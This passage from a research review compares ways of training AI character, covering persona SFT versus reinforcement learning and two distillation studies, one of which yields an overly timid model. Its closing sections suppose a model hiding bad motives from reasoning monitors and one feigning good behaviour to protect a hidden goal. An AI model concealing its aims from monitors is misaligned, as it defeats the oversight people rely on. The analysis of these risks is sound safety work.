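| SFT | the dataset's, rewritten in the persona's style | yes | 3.31 |
| SFT | written by larger models (three versions) | no | 2.72–3.12 |
| SFT | written by larger models (three versions) | yes | 2.97–3.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | the model's own | no | 3.06 |
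| Reinforcement learning | the model's own | yes | 3.41 |

With the same SFT loss, consistency ranged from 2.53 to 3.31 depending on the training text, but the best SFT and reinforcement learning versions differed by only 0.10. Reinforcement learning without personas made the model slightly worse at staying in character, although it used the model's own text.

The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so it never directly rewarded a persona. Oh and colleagues suggest that such a reward favours whatever styles lead to correct answers. The model practises mostly in its default style unless the training prompts include personas, in which case it practises getting the right answer in many styles.

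The loss mattered more for mathematical accuracy. On a harder set of problems, the model's average accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.4% after SFT on the restyled solutions, but rose to 47.1% after reinforcement learning with personas. A developer who cares about both persona and ability therefore needs to consider the loss as well as the text.

### Token scores and the model's own text

*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), from Baseten's research group, is the smallest of these experiments and tries to separate the source of the text from the kind of feedback. Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Kirkby and O'Neill shortened Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained the model on prompts about violence, incitement and privacy violations. They tested it on 50 nonsensical questions from unrelated fields to see whether it noticed the problem. One question assumes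 that programmers' acceptance of AI suggestions will keep rising steadily until it reaches 100%.

The student never saw the constitution, but the teacher or judge did. Only on-policy self-distillation improved the student's ability to reject nonsense. Three other methods left it at the level of the original model:

- self-distillation on replies that the teacher wrote
- reinforcement learning on the student's own replies, with a single score for each
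- SFT on the student's own replies after rounds of criticism and revision

The improved model still answered sensible versions of another 50 questions, so it wasn't refusing everything. This evidence suggests that the student needed both text it had written itself and a score for every token.

Baseten's comparison with teacher-written replies did not test ordinary SFT, however. It kept the on-policy loss, which weights each token by the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, whereas SFT would weight every token of the teacher's reply equally. This loss failed on the teacher's text, but SFT on the same text might have done better. The test also used only one small model and 50 questions, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and noticing a false premise is only a small part of having a character.

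### A risk-averse character on four models

A larger study gives mixed results. Dhoot and colleagues used on-policy distillation to instil risk aversion. The student responded to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise, and a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt scored every token. Over 500 steps, the student wrote 24 to 31 million tokens in most runs. None of the prompts looked like the test questions.

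The table shows how often each model chose correctly. The "original" rows average three tests with medium to astronomical stakes, in the format that SFT and DPO had trained on. The "changed" rows average four tests that altered the format:

| Model | Format | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Distilled | Constitution in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Original | 44% | 69% | 47% | 54% | 85% |
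| | Changed | 55% | 55% | 52% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Original | 19% | 19% | 43% | 39% | 86% |
| | Changed | 28% | 46% | 49% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Original | 10% | 66% | 11% | 86% | 87% |
| | Changed | 47% | 85% | 46% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Original | 14% | 47% | 13% | 91% | 88% |
| | Changed | 53% | 63% | 51% | 75% | 84% |

Distillation won easily on the Gemma models in a format not used in training, but on the Qwen models it won only when the format changed. One possible reason is that the original test's prompt includes instructions to think briefly and not explain calculations, while the constitution includes an instruction to write the calculation out. The changed tests had no such restriction, and the distilled Qwen models often wrote thousands of tokens before dividing a budget.

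On a test where the favourable gamble was the right choice, the distilled version of the larger Gemma model never chose it, although the untrained model and the one with the constitution in its prompt always did. When asked to divide a budget, the distilled model put nothing into the gamble. The constitution includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", but the distilled model was timid in these tests.

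A close match to the teacher in training didn't guarantee the same behaviour in the tests. By the end of training, the best distilled version of Qwen3.8 27B had a reverse KL of about 0.012 per token on the training situations, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.021. In the original format, the Qwen student fell far short of its teacher, while the Gemma student slightly surpassed its own. On-policy distillation corrects a student only in the situations that the training prompts lead it into.

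The study can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the distilled models also had a different source of text, different prompts and far more training text. Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve constitutions for each model using the original tests, while each SFT or DPO result comes from one run. This selection favours distillation, especially in the original test format. Training length also mattered, because the Gemma models hardly changed over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. In a shorter experiment, distillation might have seemed not to work on them.

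### When a model shouldn't write its own training text

On-policy training can be less predictable than SFT on a fixed dataset. The student's early outputs shape the text it learns from later, so two runs with the same settings may produce different characters. Most of these experiments ran each method only once, so they don't measure how much the results vary between runs.

If a student model reasons before answering and the teacher also scores that reasoning, the student may learn to keep bad motives out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. People who monitor the reasoning would then lose a useful warning. A developer can leave the reasoning tokens out of the loss, but the character may then shape the model's thinking less.

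A model that might have hidden aims may also be better trained on another model's text. Suppose a model behaves well only to protect a hidden goal. If it writes its own training text, training strengthens both the good replies and the internal processes that produced them, including the hidden goal. Another model's text probably comes from different processes, so training on it might weaken those processes over time. By the same reasoning, a model that already has good motives should write its own text to preserve them.

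None of the experiments above tests this argument, and it depends on an uncertain assumption about what training strengthens. A model with a hidden goal might learn to imitate another model's replies in order to serve that goal. But if the argument is right, self-distillation is an especially poor choice for such a model, because the model is its own teacher. An independent teacher would help only in part, because it can correct only what the student writes, and the student may never reveal its goal during training.
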